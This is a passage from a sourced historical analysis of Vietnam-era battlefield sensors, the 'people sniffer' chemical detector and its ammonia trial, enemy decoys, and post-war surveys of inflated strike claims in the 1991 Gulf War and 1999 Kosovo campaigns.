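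In spring 1971 the Air Force tried a third kind of measurement, using a new detector that picked up radio noise from the ignition systems of petrol engines. Between 27 March and 3 June, aircraft dropped 44 of these detectors at places that other sensors already covered. Their readings agreed with those of the acoustic or seismic sensors about 80% of the time. The new detectors could not detect diesel engines, and lightning triggered false detections.

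The 80% figure measures only agreement between sensors. When two sensors disagreed, the test could not show which was wrong, and when they agreed, both might have been responding to something other than a truck. Measuring accuracy would have required an observer by the road. The CIA had trained Lao tribesmen to watch the trail, but American commanders doubted that their reports were reliable.

Designers also expected the enemy to interfere. Rosenau writes that the ADSID had a self-destruct mechanism to prevent tampering and spoofing. Hoàng and Trương describe such mechanisms as a way to keep the North Vietnamese from learning how the sensors worked. A self-destruct mechanism can stop someone who opens the case, but it can't prevent a person from fooling the sensor by making a noise beside it.

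### Countermeasures on the trail

North Vietnamese troops had to find the sensors before they could destroy, avoid or deceive them. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, whom Nalty cites, said the troops believed they could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived more gently and whatever it released fell more slowly. Soldiers who knew roughly where a sensor had landed could then look for it.

The evidence that the North Vietnamese destroyed sensors is strong, because microphones recorded them trying. The Air Force played one tape to a Senate committee. It recorded axes as a work crew cut down a tree to reach a sensor caught in its branches, then a crash and screams as the tree fell on them. In another recording, a North Vietnamese sergeant told a soldier to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend to make a dress.

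There is less evidence that North Vietnamese troops also misled the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they herded animals along the trail to set the sensors off, but it cites no witness or document. The trick is plausible because a herd walking along a road would shake the ground at one sensor after another, so a string of sensors would guard against this kind of false alarm less well than against those caused by frogs. A magnetic sensor would still reveal the trick. But animals also walked along the trail on their own, and a seismic sensor could not show whether anyone was driving them.

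The story that troops used petrol-soaked rags to fake hits on trucks can be traced to only one source. Rosenau takes it from Michael Haas's history of Air Force special operations, published in 1997, a quarter of a century after the campaign ended. Better evidence of the same kind of trick elsewhere gives the story some support. In August 1964, the crews of North Vietnamese boats under air attack lit smoke pots to make the boats look as if they were already burning. American aircraft photographed the boats, and Puchalla judged the deception "quite successful" in *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, a CIA study.

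Puchalla also describes bomb craters painted on the runway at Hoa Lac airfield to make it look damaged. Photo interpreters saw through the trick because the craters had no depth and cast no shadows. At river crossings, crews removed the decking from cable bridges by day, leaving only cables that were almost invisible from the air. They also floated sections of railway bridge downstream so that the bridge looked out of use. North Vietnam clearly faked damage, and the rags fit that practice, but how common they were on the trail is unknown.

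Some concealment made roads easier to spot. In August 1965, road crews in Laos covered exposed stretches of a new road with bamboo trellises and foliage. Puchalla writes that the trellises formed a regular grid that stood out against the jungle and revealed exactly where the road ran.

Puchalla concludes that the North Vietnamese diverted some attacks but that their deception generally failed, chiefly because of "the zealous efforts of the photo interpreter". His evidence is biased towards that conclusion, since he could only include tricks that interpreters had seen through. A decoy that fooled everyone would appear in his photographs as a real gun or aircraft. He also notes that a very crude dummy may fool a pilot flying past at high speed, while only the best will mislead someone who can study a photograph.

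### Where the taped truck noises come from

Histories of the trail often repeat the claim that North Vietnamese troops played recordings of trucks to the American microphones. The story is appealing because the deception costs so little compared with the system it defeats, and that appeal is a good reason to check it.

In his 2001 study for the RAND Corporation, Rosenau writes cautiously that "it appears" the North Vietnamese were frequently able to destroy, disable or deceive the sensors, and he lists the recordings as one of several methods. A single footnote supports the sentence, citing John Van Dyke's *North Vietnam's Strategy for Survival* (1972) and Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computers in the Cold War, without showing which book supports which claim. The story of the recordings was in print before the war ended if it comes from Van Dyke, but appeared more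 than 20 years later if it comes only from Edwards.

Nalty is more cautious still, writing that troops who had located a sensor could deceive it "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". His note for the passage lists Robert Shaplen's *Bitter Victory* (1986), Denis Warner's *Certain Victory* (1978) and Tad Szulc's *The Illusion of Peace* (1978). The same note covers remarks about recognising sensor drops, which Nalty attributes by name to General Dinh Duc Thieu, but he does not attribute the claim about recordings to him.

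The modern versions therefore draw on at least two groups of older books, some of which appeared within a few years of the events. This makes the claim less likely to be a late invention, though the earlier authors may all have heard the same rumour. Neither Rosenau nor Nalty gives a date, place or unit for the claim, or describes an air strike that a recording provoked.

Puchalla does not mention recordings either, but he was writing about aerial photography and had no particular reason to discuss microphones on the ground.

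Hoàng and Trương do not mention taped noise, although Vietnamese accounts might be expected to settle the matter, since the people who made the recordings would have been proud of them. They credit the defeat of the American campaign mainly to roads hidden under cover and to anti-aircraft fire, and they rely heavily on American sources, including Nalty, for how the sensor system worked. In a preface written in 2008 to *5 đường mòn Hồ Chí Minh*, a history of the trail and four other supply routes, Đặng (2020) complains that American publications had contained little about how the Vietnamese fooled American technology. He regards those stories as some of the most interesting of the war.

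Đặng dismisses as a fable a story from American sources that Viet Cong intelligence broke into U.S. military communications and ordered American aircraft to bomb their own bases. He also thinks that many Vietnamese books on the trail celebrate achievements more than they describe what happened. His preface supports the general claim that deception took place but does not confirm this particular method.

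Judging by what is known about the equipment, a tape player in one spot would set off the microphones within earshot, but it would not trigger a series of sensors along the road at the speed of a truck. It also would not shake the ground like a truck, contain as much steel, or give off ignition noise. It would therefore make a poor imitation of a moving convoy, though it might make a fair one of a truck park, where engines idle in one place. The Air Force did use sensor data to find truck parks, and it could bomb them at any time. Somebody probably tried the trick, but no available evidence shows that it made much difference.

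### Counting destroyed trucks

The Air Force measured its success by the number of trucks it hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives its rounded claims for three dry seasons (November to May), when most traffic moved. The table shows each claim after two discounts that American officials applied at the time.

| Dry season | Trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
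|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Other sources give different figures for the last claim. Nalty gives more than 19,000 trucks and notes that the Air Force later tightened its criteria and subtracted 1,500. Rosenau reports a claim of 25,000 trucks destroyed between October 1970 and May 1971, with many more damaged. Nalty's figure is probably closer to the original claim, because he cites the Air Force's own report on the campaign, while Rosenau cites a book published in 1986. By Nalty's count, the Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons.

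Senate staff wrote in April 1971 that most American officials did not take the figures seriously and that even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. One reason for doubt was that the latest total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the U.S. embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%. The CIA said that its agents in the enemy's ranks contradicted the Air Force's numbers. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the discount arbitrary and says that CIA reports were not always accurate either. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but its criticism is fair because neither agency had derived its discount from a count of wrecked trucks.

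Counting the trucks destroyed was almost impossible. The crews of the B-57G, a bomber refitted for night attacks, sighted 759 trucks, attacked 565 and claimed to have destroyed 363. In most cases, Nalty writes, no wreckage lay on the road afterwards. The bomber could not film its own hits because the explosions blinded its television camera. The Air Force tried sending a slower gunship to take the pictures, but gave up because the two aircraft might collide in the dark. Although damage was so hard to confirm, General William Momyer, a former commander of the air force in Vietnam, credited another aircraft, the AC-130 gunship, with exactly 9.72 trucks per flight.

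The truck claims are also a poor measure of how well the sensors worked, because the published totals do not separate trucks that Igloo White had located from the rest. The AC-130 was the most effective weapon against trucks, and it mostly found its own targets, with infrared and low-light cameras and a device that detected engines from up to 10 miles away. In Commando Bolt, an operation that did depend on the network, crews used sensor signals and radio navigation to bomb convoys at night. Air Force General Slay doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation".

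Occasionally a sensor recorded the result of an attack. On one tape, a truck idles in a truck park, someone shouts, engines start and horns sound, and then a jet arrives and bombs explode. Afterwards the surviving trucks drive away. This is better evidence than a fire seen from the air, because the listener knows that real people and vehicles were there and that some escaped. But the listener still cannot tell how many trucks were wrecked.

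The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the Air Force's claims about the number of trucks it destroyed in Laos. He found that the claimed number roughly matches the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. Mark accepts that this does not prove the claims. He argues only that there is no gross discrepancy and that the claims are a reasonable starting point.

Nalty's figures give this argument only limited support. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. The Air Force claimed 16,000 destroyed or damaged in the two dry seasons that ended in 1969 and 1970. The totals are similar, but if imports replaced those losses, very few new trucks would have been left for the rest of the country or to replace those that wore out. The claim of about 20,000 for the following season is harder to reconcile with imports. In 1971 North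 Vietnam ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had bought from all suppliers in 1970, but that was still fewer than 6,000.

A truck damaged by a bomb could return to the road and perhaps be counted again. Claims could therefore far exceed truck imports even if every pilot reported honestly.

Imports are also an ambiguous guide to losses. North Vietnam was preparing a major invasion for the spring of 1972, and 80% of the Soviet vehicles reached the country at least six weeks before the attack. Nalty thinks North Vietnam more likely ordered them to cover future losses than to replace past ones. The total volume of North Vietnamese imports almost tripled in 1971, far more than was needed to replace goods lost on the trail.

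Officials who looked at cargo instead of trucks reached more modest conclusions. Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analysed the war for the Defense Department, suggested that more than two thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, a general who had headed Air Force intelligence in Vietnam, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's logistics. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, was more positive, arguing that deliveries had fallen sharply in the last two dry seasons and that North Vietnam may have invaded because its stocks in the South were running down. All three judgments depend on knowing how much was moving, and in May 1972 Air Force analysts admitted that their estimates had been wrong.

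### Khe Sanh and the tanks of 1972

The same technology had worked well at Khe Sanh. In January 1968, as North Vietnamese forces besieged the Marine base there, American commanders used sensors intended for the barrier in Vietnam to help defend it. The sensors tracked the attackers very effectively, and even the Marines said so, though they had strongly opposed the barrier scheme. The task was easier than watching the trail because the attackers had to approach a fixed base and the defenders had a limited area to cover.

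North Vietnam could evade the sensors on the trail by using roads they did not cover. In the spring of 1972, its tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected. General Lucius Clay, commander of the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the network had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at his headquarters, replied that the sensors had not failed. He said it was a mistake to assume that they covered the whole road system, since much of the equipment might have come by "motorable routes that we don't know about".

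Sturdevant's explanation protected the equipment's reputation, but other evidence supports it. At the height of the bombing, North Vietnam was building one or two miles of new road a day. The Air Force could place sensors only along roads it had already found, and a jet flying fast over defended jungle could not drop each one exactly where the planners wanted it. Sturdevant believed that sensors could have detected the build-up if reconnaissance had found most of the routes and the Air Force had used many more sensors, but that this would have taken too many lives and too much money.

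Decoys add false reports, so they cannot explain why tanks were missing from the network's reports. They could have contributed indirectly by drawing attention away from the real routes, but Sturdevant does not suggest this.

Ordinary problems also made the bombing less effective. In the dry season, ground haze dulled the B-57G's sensors, and flares could blind them. Anti-aircraft gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in four dry seasons and forced others to fly too high for their sensors to work well. In the last campaign, missiles drove the AC-130 away from the busiest parts of the trail. The Air Force scheduled daytime bombers to return in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, before the night patrols had arrived. North Vietnamese drivers noticed the gap and ran convoys during it. The bombing did not stop the trucks, and Colonel William Skliar, who ran the control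 centre for the air strikes in 1970–71, complained that the Air Force bombed the same stretches of road every year until each looked like "a small section of the surface of the moon".

Poor damage assessment explains much of the uncertainty about truck losses, with or without deception. A burning rag, a burning tree, a secondary explosion in a fuel dump, or a damaged truck that two pilots each counted could all produce false claims, because they all look like a fire in the jungle at night. Taking 30% or 75% off the total corrects for all these errors together, so it cannot show how many resulted from enemy deception.

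The effect of decoys on the sensors is equally hard to isolate. A false convoy would have added to the traffic count and drawn bombs onto an empty road, but the record would show only a detection followed by a strike. If the noise then stopped, the "worm" that represented the convoy on the screen would have disappeared, just as it did when bombs hit real trucks.

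## A controlled test of the chemical detector used in Vietnam

American forces seldom learned what had set off a sensor on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, but the Stanford scientist John Baldeschwieler tested the Army's chemical detector, the people sniffer, with measured releases of ammonia. It responded to them at random. The Army went on using the detector for years, and at least one division ranked it second only to eyesight as a way of finding enemy troops.

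### How the detector worked

During the Second World War, German submarines began using a snorkel, a thin pipe that let them run their diesel engines underwater. This made them almost impossible to see, but they left a trail of exhaust in the air. As Kirby explains in Army Chemical Review, U.S. Navy aircraft flew low over the sea and drew air through a damp felt filter into a chamber. Expanding the chamber cooled the moist air and turned some of the water into fog. Water condenses around particles, so a sample with more exhaust made more fog, and an electrical measurement of the fog gave a particle count.

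General Electric adapted this chamber for the Army in 1965. Sweat contains ammonia, but ammonia is a gas, so it had to become a solid before the chamber could count it. Baldeschwieler, in *John D. Baldeschwieler*, an oral history recorded in 2001, recalls that the company put a wick containing hydrochloric acid in front of the chamber. The two chemicals combine into particles of ammonium chloride:

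NH₃ + HCl → NH₄Cl

The detector's chamber responds to very small numbers of particles, and the engineers reasoned that it would register the small amount of ammonia a person gives off. But it counts every particle that reaches it, including particles from wood smoke and engine exhaust, so a high count does not by itself show that the air contained ammonia.

Laemlein's *XM-2 Personnel Detector* dates the use of the backpack version, the XM2, to 1967. It registered its carrier's scent and ticked loudly, and soldiers disliked carrying it into a possible ambush. The Army then mounted the detector on helicopters as the XM3, which contained two identical units working in different modes. Kirby distinguishes an "ammonia detection mode" from the device's ability to detect smoke, so one mode apparently used the acid to detect ammonia while the other counted particles already in the air.

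### Flying a sniffer mission

Sniffer helicopters flew across the wind, 50 feet above the ground or the treetops, and searched in strips 300 feet wide. Two gunships followed at a higher altitude. The operator first established a background level of 30 to 40 units, then reported readings with four code words, two of which (ALPHA and CHARLIE) meant that people were present. Over tall jungle, the intake was much more than 50 feet from anyone on the ground.

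The detector needed winds below 10 miles per hour and a neutral temperature gradient, in which the air has little tendency to rise or sink. In the early morning it worked best over flat land and poorly over jungle, but by midday jungle was the better place to search. Rain helped by washing other particles out of the air. Smoke and vehicle exhaust interfered with the readings. The freelance writer Téa Sambuco writes that crews could not use the detector near American bases or populated areas.

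Even in good conditions, a reading could be hours out of date, and a guerrilla unit could have walked a long way by then. Deepe wrote during the war that the machine measured ammonia from people and water buffalo that were there or had been there in the previous six hours.

In 1970 the detector became standard equipment, and crews used it almost every day. By then a gunship usually flew 500 feet above the sniffer, with a command ship 1,000 feet above it to record the results. When the readings indicated people, the crews could attack the spot with clusters of bombs containing CS, a riot-control gas.

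### Soldiers, civilians and animals

Neither ammonia nor smoke shows whether the person below is a soldier. Baldeschwieler agreed with his interviewer that the crews could not know whether they had found soldiers or children. On the flights he joined, a chemical officer watched a needle bounce back and forth and at some point called out "Mark!" The crew then dropped a flare for an air strike or noted the coordinates for artillery.

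Readings were labeled "enemy" because of their location. Elgin, who remembers the Army firing artillery at these readings, explains that if there was urine where there were no friendly troops, it had to be the enemy's. That reasoning works only where no civilians live or travel. Gunfire from below was a more useful second sign because it couldn't have come from unarmed villagers.

In a reader's comment below Laemlein's article, a man says an engineer who had worked with the airborne version of the detector told him that air strikes on strong readings over thick jungle had killed quite a few elephants. This is hearsay, but it fits the practice of attacking a reading without seeing what had caused it.

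### The trial with known ammonia

The Army bought the detector before anyone had tested it properly. In June 1967, a Time magazine article, reprinted in Flashbak's *The Vietnam War People Sniffer*, reported that the device had proved able to locate hidden enemy forces and that dozens of infantry and artillery units would receive it. The Army Scientific Advisory Panel asked Baldeschwieler, one of its members, to find out whether the claims were true.

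The developers already had some evidence that the detector worked. General Electric could detect a person in a clean, isolated chamber, and even tell smokers from non-smokers, but only at short range. In Panama, the developers had tested the backpack version on a trail where American soldiers sat in a mock ambush. A soldier carrying the detector walked down the trail, dropped a card as soon as he thought he had a signal, then went back and did it again. At the end of the day, the cards formed a neat bell curve around the ambush, which they took as proof.

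Baldeschwieler found from the data that the soldiers had walked the full distance on the first run and shorter and shorter distances as the day grew warm. He concluded that the cards showed only how far the soldiers were willing to walk. Runs along the same trail without an ambush would have revealed the problem, because the cards would have formed much the same curve.

Baldeschwieler spent about a month in Southeast Asia and flew with the helicopter crews. He came to think the detector's needle was moving at random, though he could not be sure at the time. The crews did sometimes find people, but they flew a similar pattern every day, and he suspected that the observer was responding to other clues, perhaps without realising it. He recommended a controlled experiment.

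A month or two later, his team set up a tank of ammonia in the Florida Everglades. They metered the gas leaving the tank and measured the weather. Kirby writes that when helicopters flew the detector under these controlled conditions, it responded randomly. Baldeschwieler says that the "distance and concentration profile simply didn't work", probably meaning that the gas became too thin to detect before it reached the aircraft.

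Kirby seems to place the trial in Vietnam in 1967, but Baldeschwieler's account is first-hand and more specific about the location. He also remembers leaving Vietnam just before the Tet offensive began in January 1968, so the trial may have taken place early that year.

Neither account gives the release rate, the number of flights or the readings. Both also rely on the same man's memory of events more than 30 years earlier, because Kirby cites *John D. Baldeschwieler* (2003), an interview that Baldeschwieler gave two years after the first. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam, a unit that tested new equipment, also worked on airborne people sniffers. *Logistical Support of Airmobile Operations information*, a page from the Vietnam Helicopter Pilots Association, lists the project but not its results.

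Even without the numbers, the trial is better evidence about ammonia than anything from the battlefield, because the team knew when ammonia was present and how much. It does not show whether the detector was useful for other reasons. Baldeschwieler called the ammonia theory "completely fallacious" but thought the device very effective where the air normally held few particles. Large North Vietnamese units cooked on small charcoal grills and ran generators whose brushes gave off particles. Almost any substantial human activity would have raised the particle count. His favourable judgment has less support than his finding about ammonia, because he describes no controlled test with smoke.

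### Why users trusted it

In August 1969, well over a year after the trial, the 25th Infantry Division issued a report on lessons from its operations. According to Kirby, who cites the report, the division considered the people sniffer a valid indicator of enemy troops in bunker complexes and similar targets, and the most reliable means of detection after visual sighting. This does not necessarily contradict Baldeschwieler, because a detector that responds randomly to ammonia could still pick up smoke from an occupied bunker complex.

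But ranking a detector against other methods requires counting its misses and false alarms, and Kirby mentions no such count. He writes instead that finding dead soldiers and destroyed bunkers usually confirmed the belief that the sniffer was reliable.

Counting only the finds can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a crew flies over 500 patches of jungle, 100 of which hold enemy troops, and the detector gives an alarm at random on one patch in ten. About ten of its 50 alarms fall on enemy positions, so troops who search those 50 patches report about ten finds of bodies and bunkers. The other 90 or so enemy positions are among the 450 patches that nobody searches. One patch in five holds the enemy whether or not there was an alarm, so the detector is no better than chance. To discover this, the Army would have had to search some of the patches without an alarm.

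Even the 40 empty patches might not have counted against the detector. An officer who found nobody could conclude that the enemy had just left, since traces lingered for hours, or he could blame an animal. If the response to ammonia was random, the stories about monkeys and water buffalo setting off the detector are doubtful too, because those alarms would have depended on the same chemistry. A crew that got an alarm and then saw a buffalo would naturally have connected the two.

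Crews also tended to fly where they already expected the enemy. Once, Air Force photographs and infrared images suggested that two North Vietnamese divisions might be near Cam Duc, and the Army sent a sniffer mission to check. The mission confirmed that enemy troops were there, but the helicopters used all their ammunition and one suffered heavy damage. If the damage came from ground fire, as seems likely, the crews would have reached the same conclusion without a detector.

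Press reports credited the sniffer in similar circumstances. Light Horse Air Cav's *'People Sniffer' Flushes Enemy* (1967) describes a 9th Infantry Division helicopter that carried the device and killed a hidden sniper, but he had already fired on it. In June 1968 the news agency UPI reported, in a story reproduced in VHPA's *Pacific Stars and Stripes information*, that troops using the sniffer had killed 124 enemy soldiers in the Mekong Delta, in an offensive in which 11 Americans died. A body count does not show how many alarms led to nothing, or how many of the dead the troops would have found anyway.

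The Navy's detector had recovered its reputation in a similar way. Patrol crews thought poorly of it, but during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a patrol plane whose other equipment had failed used it to find a Soviet submarine, according to a former Navy pilot whom Kirby interviewed. After that, the Navy again regarded it as essential.

Some units ran their own simple tests. Jostes, in *Threat from below*, recalls that his helicopter company received a sniffer around the time of North Vietnam's Easter offensive in 1972. The crew flew it over their own fire base and the surrounding area, were satisfied, and used it in the following weeks. A fire base has engines and cooking as well as people, so a high reading there would not have shown that the detector could find soldiers hiding in the jungle.

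Some people who flew these missions did not believe in them. On Centaurs in Vietnam, a website for air cavalry veterans, Pat Eastes calls them one of the biggest wastes of rockets, ammunition and fuel his unit was ever involved in. Elgin considered them badly conceived and very risky. Like the 25th Division's ranking, these opinions do not measure how well the device worked.

### Urine, smoke and the decoy story

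Accounts differ on which system the urine buckets were meant to fool. In Army Chemical Review, Kirby describes them as decoys for the people sniffer and adds that enemy troops also lit fires to confuse it. He cites a report on a January 1971 conference about the war, which the Army's Edgewood Arsenal published that October. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the buckets as a trick against Igloo White and lists the people sniffer among that network's sensors, but cites no source for the story.

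Kirby's version has better support. His source dates from the war, and his version makes more technical sense because urine has no effect on a microphone or a seismic sensor. The people sniffer also needed an operator to carry it or fly with it, whereas the sensors on the trail worked unattended.

It is unclear how common the buckets were. In July 1969, MACV, the U.S. headquarters in Vietnam, circulated a confidential bulletin about deception, based on reports from its units (MACV, 1969). The headquarters had received few reports of enemy deception apart from false radio messages, and warned that such deception was hard to substantiate. The bulletin's examples include enemy soldiers in friendly uniforms and a dummy soldier placed about 30 metres from two enemy positions, apparently to lure aircraft into range. It does not mention urine or any other lure for the sniffer. The buckets may have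 appeared later, or units may not have thought them worth reporting.

The bulletin describes enemy radio operators who recorded allied conversations and played them back to disrupt communications. The enemy clearly had tape recorders and had thought of using them for deception, which adds a little plausibility to the story that North Vietnamese troops played recordings of trucks to the microphones on the trail.

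If Baldeschwieler was right about ammonia, the buckets probably did not work. His tank presumably released far more ammonia than a bucket of urine would, and the detector still did not respond reliably. Fires would have been a better lure. The chamber could count smoke particles without the acid, and crews had great success detecting smoke. A cooking fire in an empty clearing gives off the same smoke as one in an occupied camp. But somebody had to stay nearby to tend the fire, or at least return to light it, while a bucket could hang in a tree for days.

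Both sides seem to have believed the same mistaken explanation of how the sniffer worked. A soldier who hung up a bucket of urine and later saw shells land nearby would probably have concluded that the trick had worked, even if the needle had moved by chance. An American who found a bucket after an alarm could have concluded that the detector was sensitive enough to be fooled by urine, and so trusted it more.

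Holding fire was a sound precaution whatever the detector measured, because it kept gun smoke out of the air and avoided revealing the soldiers' positions to the helicopter crews. The Americans also fitted fake spray bars to provoke shooting. This tactic did not depend on the ammonia theory either, but a crew that came under fire already knew that enemy troops were below.

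## Post-war surveys of air strikes in Iraq and Kosovo

The number of trucks that U.S. aircraft destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail is still in dispute. After the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo war, by contrast, investigators could visit the bombed areas, in Kosovo within weeks. They found decoys, and far fewer destroyed weapons than pilots had claimed. The surveys give only limited support for the conclusion that most of the bombs were dropped on decoys.

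### What a survey adds to a pilot's report

Pilots report what their aircraft's sensors showed from thousands of feet up, whereas investigators on the ground can examine the wreckage and tell with little doubt whether a bomb hit a real tank or a wooden decoy. They can also find targets that the attacker never knew about. When the Gulf War ended, American intelligence listed eight Iraqi nuclear sites and judged five destroyed, two damaged and one still operational. By the end of October 1991, UN inspectors had uncovered 21 sites, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Even if the wartime assessment was correct for all eight listed sites, it gave a badly wrong picture of the nuclear programme.

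Finding no wreck proves much less than finding one, because the owner may have towed a damaged tank away for repair. The later investigators arrive, the more time the owner has had to clear the site. If a weapon is missing, investigators may have to rely on the owner's account of what happened to it.

The people who pay for a survey often have a stake in its findings. The Secretary of the Air Force commissioned the Gulf War survey, although a Johns Hopkins professor, Eliot Cohen, directed it and an outside committee reviewed the work. Its staff had no access to Iraqi records, whereas the staff of a similar American survey after the Second World War could use captured German documents. On the hunt for Iraq's missiles, however, the survey contradicts the Air Force's own claims, which makes its findings easier to believe.

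### The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scuds

Iraq fired 88 Scuds, modified ballistic missiles of Soviet design, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain during the war. They were too inaccurate to do much military damage. But as Rosenau explains, American leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab states would then leave the coalition against Iraq, so destroying the launchers became urgent.

American intelligence knew of 28 fixed launchers at five sites in western Iraq. Coalition aircraft attacked these sites on the first night of the war, and Iraq fired its first missiles at Israel the next night, from mobile launchers it had already hidden. Rosenau calls the fixed sites decoys intended to divert attention. The U.S. Air Force survey puts "decoys" in quotation marks, because the sites were real and Iraq may have decided only just before the war not to use them. Whatever Iraq intended, the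 sites did draw bombs away from the mobile launchers. It was still sensible for the coalition to attack them, since Iraq could otherwise have used them.

A mobile launcher was a large vehicle that carried a missile, raised it upright and fired it. Some were eight-wheeled Soviet trucks, and others were converted civilian tractor-trailers. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire, but Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour. The Iraqi crews hid in gullies, culverts, highway underpasses and prepared roadside pens. They also avoided radio signals that might reveal their position before a launch, apparently relying on couriers and telephone lines.

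Iraq also placed decoys in the launch areas. Some were crude, but others, including some East German ones, were very good. UN observers who later oversaw their destruction could not distinguish the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards on the ground. Most launches took place at night, however, when aircraft searched with infrared sensors and radar. The observers' visual comparison does not show how well the decoys copied a launcher's heat or radar echo. The decoys may not have needed to copy either very well, because the same sensors could not reliably distinguish a launcher from a tanker truck.

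Coalition aircraft made roughly 1,460 strikes against Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might have been hidden, such as culverts and overpasses, and about 30% hit factories and support facilities. About 215 strikes, or 15%, were reported as attacks on mobile launchers. On about 1,000 other flights, crews sent to look for Scuds dropped their bombs on something else.

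### Ninety claims and no certain kill

Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and American special forces claimed another nine to eleven. A-10 pilots claimed 51, though some of these may have been launchers for shorter-range rockets. According to Time, commanders announced a lower total of 16 mobile launchers, along with 30 fixed ones. Iraq said it had not lost any.

The U.S. Air Force survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft operating on their own had destroyed any mobile launchers, though it says they may have destroyed a handful. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that UN inspectors also found no hard evidence of a launcher destroyed from the air.

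Subtracting the launchers that survived from the number Iraq had at the start of the war gives a rough upper limit on losses. The survey reports 19 known survivors. If Iraq began with 36, as one estimate at the time put it, no more than 17 were lost, and fewer than one in five of the 90 or so claims can be right. Both figures are uncertain, because Rosenau notes that a Pentagon study considered 36 too low and that another source puts the survivors at ten. Even if only ten of 36 survived, losses would be 26, still far below the number claimed.

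The coalition did not necessarily destroy the missing launchers. A UN spokesman told Time that some launchers had been destroyed under UN supervision after the war and that Iraq claimed to have scrapped the rest itself. The inspectors had no evidence to disprove Iraq's claim. The commanders' figure of 16 is therefore possible, but so is a figure close to zero.

During the war, the claims seemed credible partly because some crews brought back convincing video. On 30 January 1991, U.S. Central Command showed journalists a recording from an F-15E fighter-bomber and said the aircraft had hit at least three mobile launchers, possibly seven. The survey concludes that the vehicles were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks.

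Iraq's rate of fire also fell, from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to an average of 1.5 a day afterwards. The drop could mean that the aircraft were destroying launchers or that crews were spending more time in hiding. Launches increased again towards the end of the war, which fits the second explanation better.

### Decoys, speed and clutter

Patrolling aircrews saw 42 Scud launches but found the target well enough to release weapons in only eight cases. The survey counted sightings of launches, which crews could see from far away at night, though Rosenau describes the 42 as sightings of launchers.

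Decoys do not explain most of these failures. A missile launch reveals a real launcher, so the crews knew roughly where to look, but in 34 cases they attacked nothing. Decoys may have added to the confusion, but a crew completely fooled by one would have bombed it, and its case would be among the eight in which crews released weapons. Even in those eight cases, the crews did not necessarily hit a launcher.

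The launchers' speed explains many of the failures. Within ten minutes of firing, a launcher could be five miles away, which left an area of about 78 square miles to search. Aircraft that arrived quickly still had to find one vehicle among many similar ones.

A trial before the war showed that Scud launchers were hard to find even without deception. In late 1990, under the name Touted Gleam, the U.S. Air Force sent several types of strike aircraft to find a real launcher at night. Unlike in the wartime searches, the launcher's location was known, and the crews had its precise coordinates. It still proved "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat.

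Strike aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas instead of over them, which probably made the search harder. Israeli critics considered this too cautious. The GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, later found that some targeting sensors were less capable than the Defense Department had reported, or did not work at all, at greater heights or in cloud, smoke, dust or humid air. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought an experienced F-15E crew had a "pretty good chance" of finding a launcher if its position was known to within a kilometre or two, but the failures in Touted Gleam make that hard to accept.

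Decoys explain the false claims better than they explain the missed launchers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) attributes the high number of false targets to Iraq's decoys and its practice of operating launchers in areas full of other vehicles. The agency's analysts reviewed images and a limited amount of gun-camera film, and found that many of the reported kills were vehicles that looked like launchers.

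The U.S. Air Force survey's full report also says that most of the claimed launchers, "though not all", were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects with "Scud-like" signatures. The survey's shorter summary, which Frontline's *weapons* quotes, says "most, if not all". The survey does not say how many of each object the crews hit, and no published count shows how many strikes in the Scud hunt hit decoys.

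### NATO's claims in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make it withdraw its forces from the province of Kosovo. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*, the Pentagon estimated on 10 June, as the bombing ended, that NATO had destroyed 122 tanks (41% of the Serbian total), 222 armoured personnel carriers (33%), and 454 artillery pieces and mortars (50%).

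The Yugoslav army's withdrawal soon raised doubts about the Pentagon's claims. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage alone. The Pentagon's percentages imply a total of about 300 tanks. If both figures are right, NATO could have destroyed about 50 at most, less than half the number the Pentagon had claimed.

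But counting the tanks that left Kosovo could not show how many NATO had destroyed, because nobody knew for certain how many had been there to start with. The Los Angeles Times (1999) gave an estimate of 400, which would allow for up to 150 losses. NATO officials claimed 150 disabled tanks at the end of the war, before General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reduced the figure to 110.

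### How NATO's team reached 93 tanks

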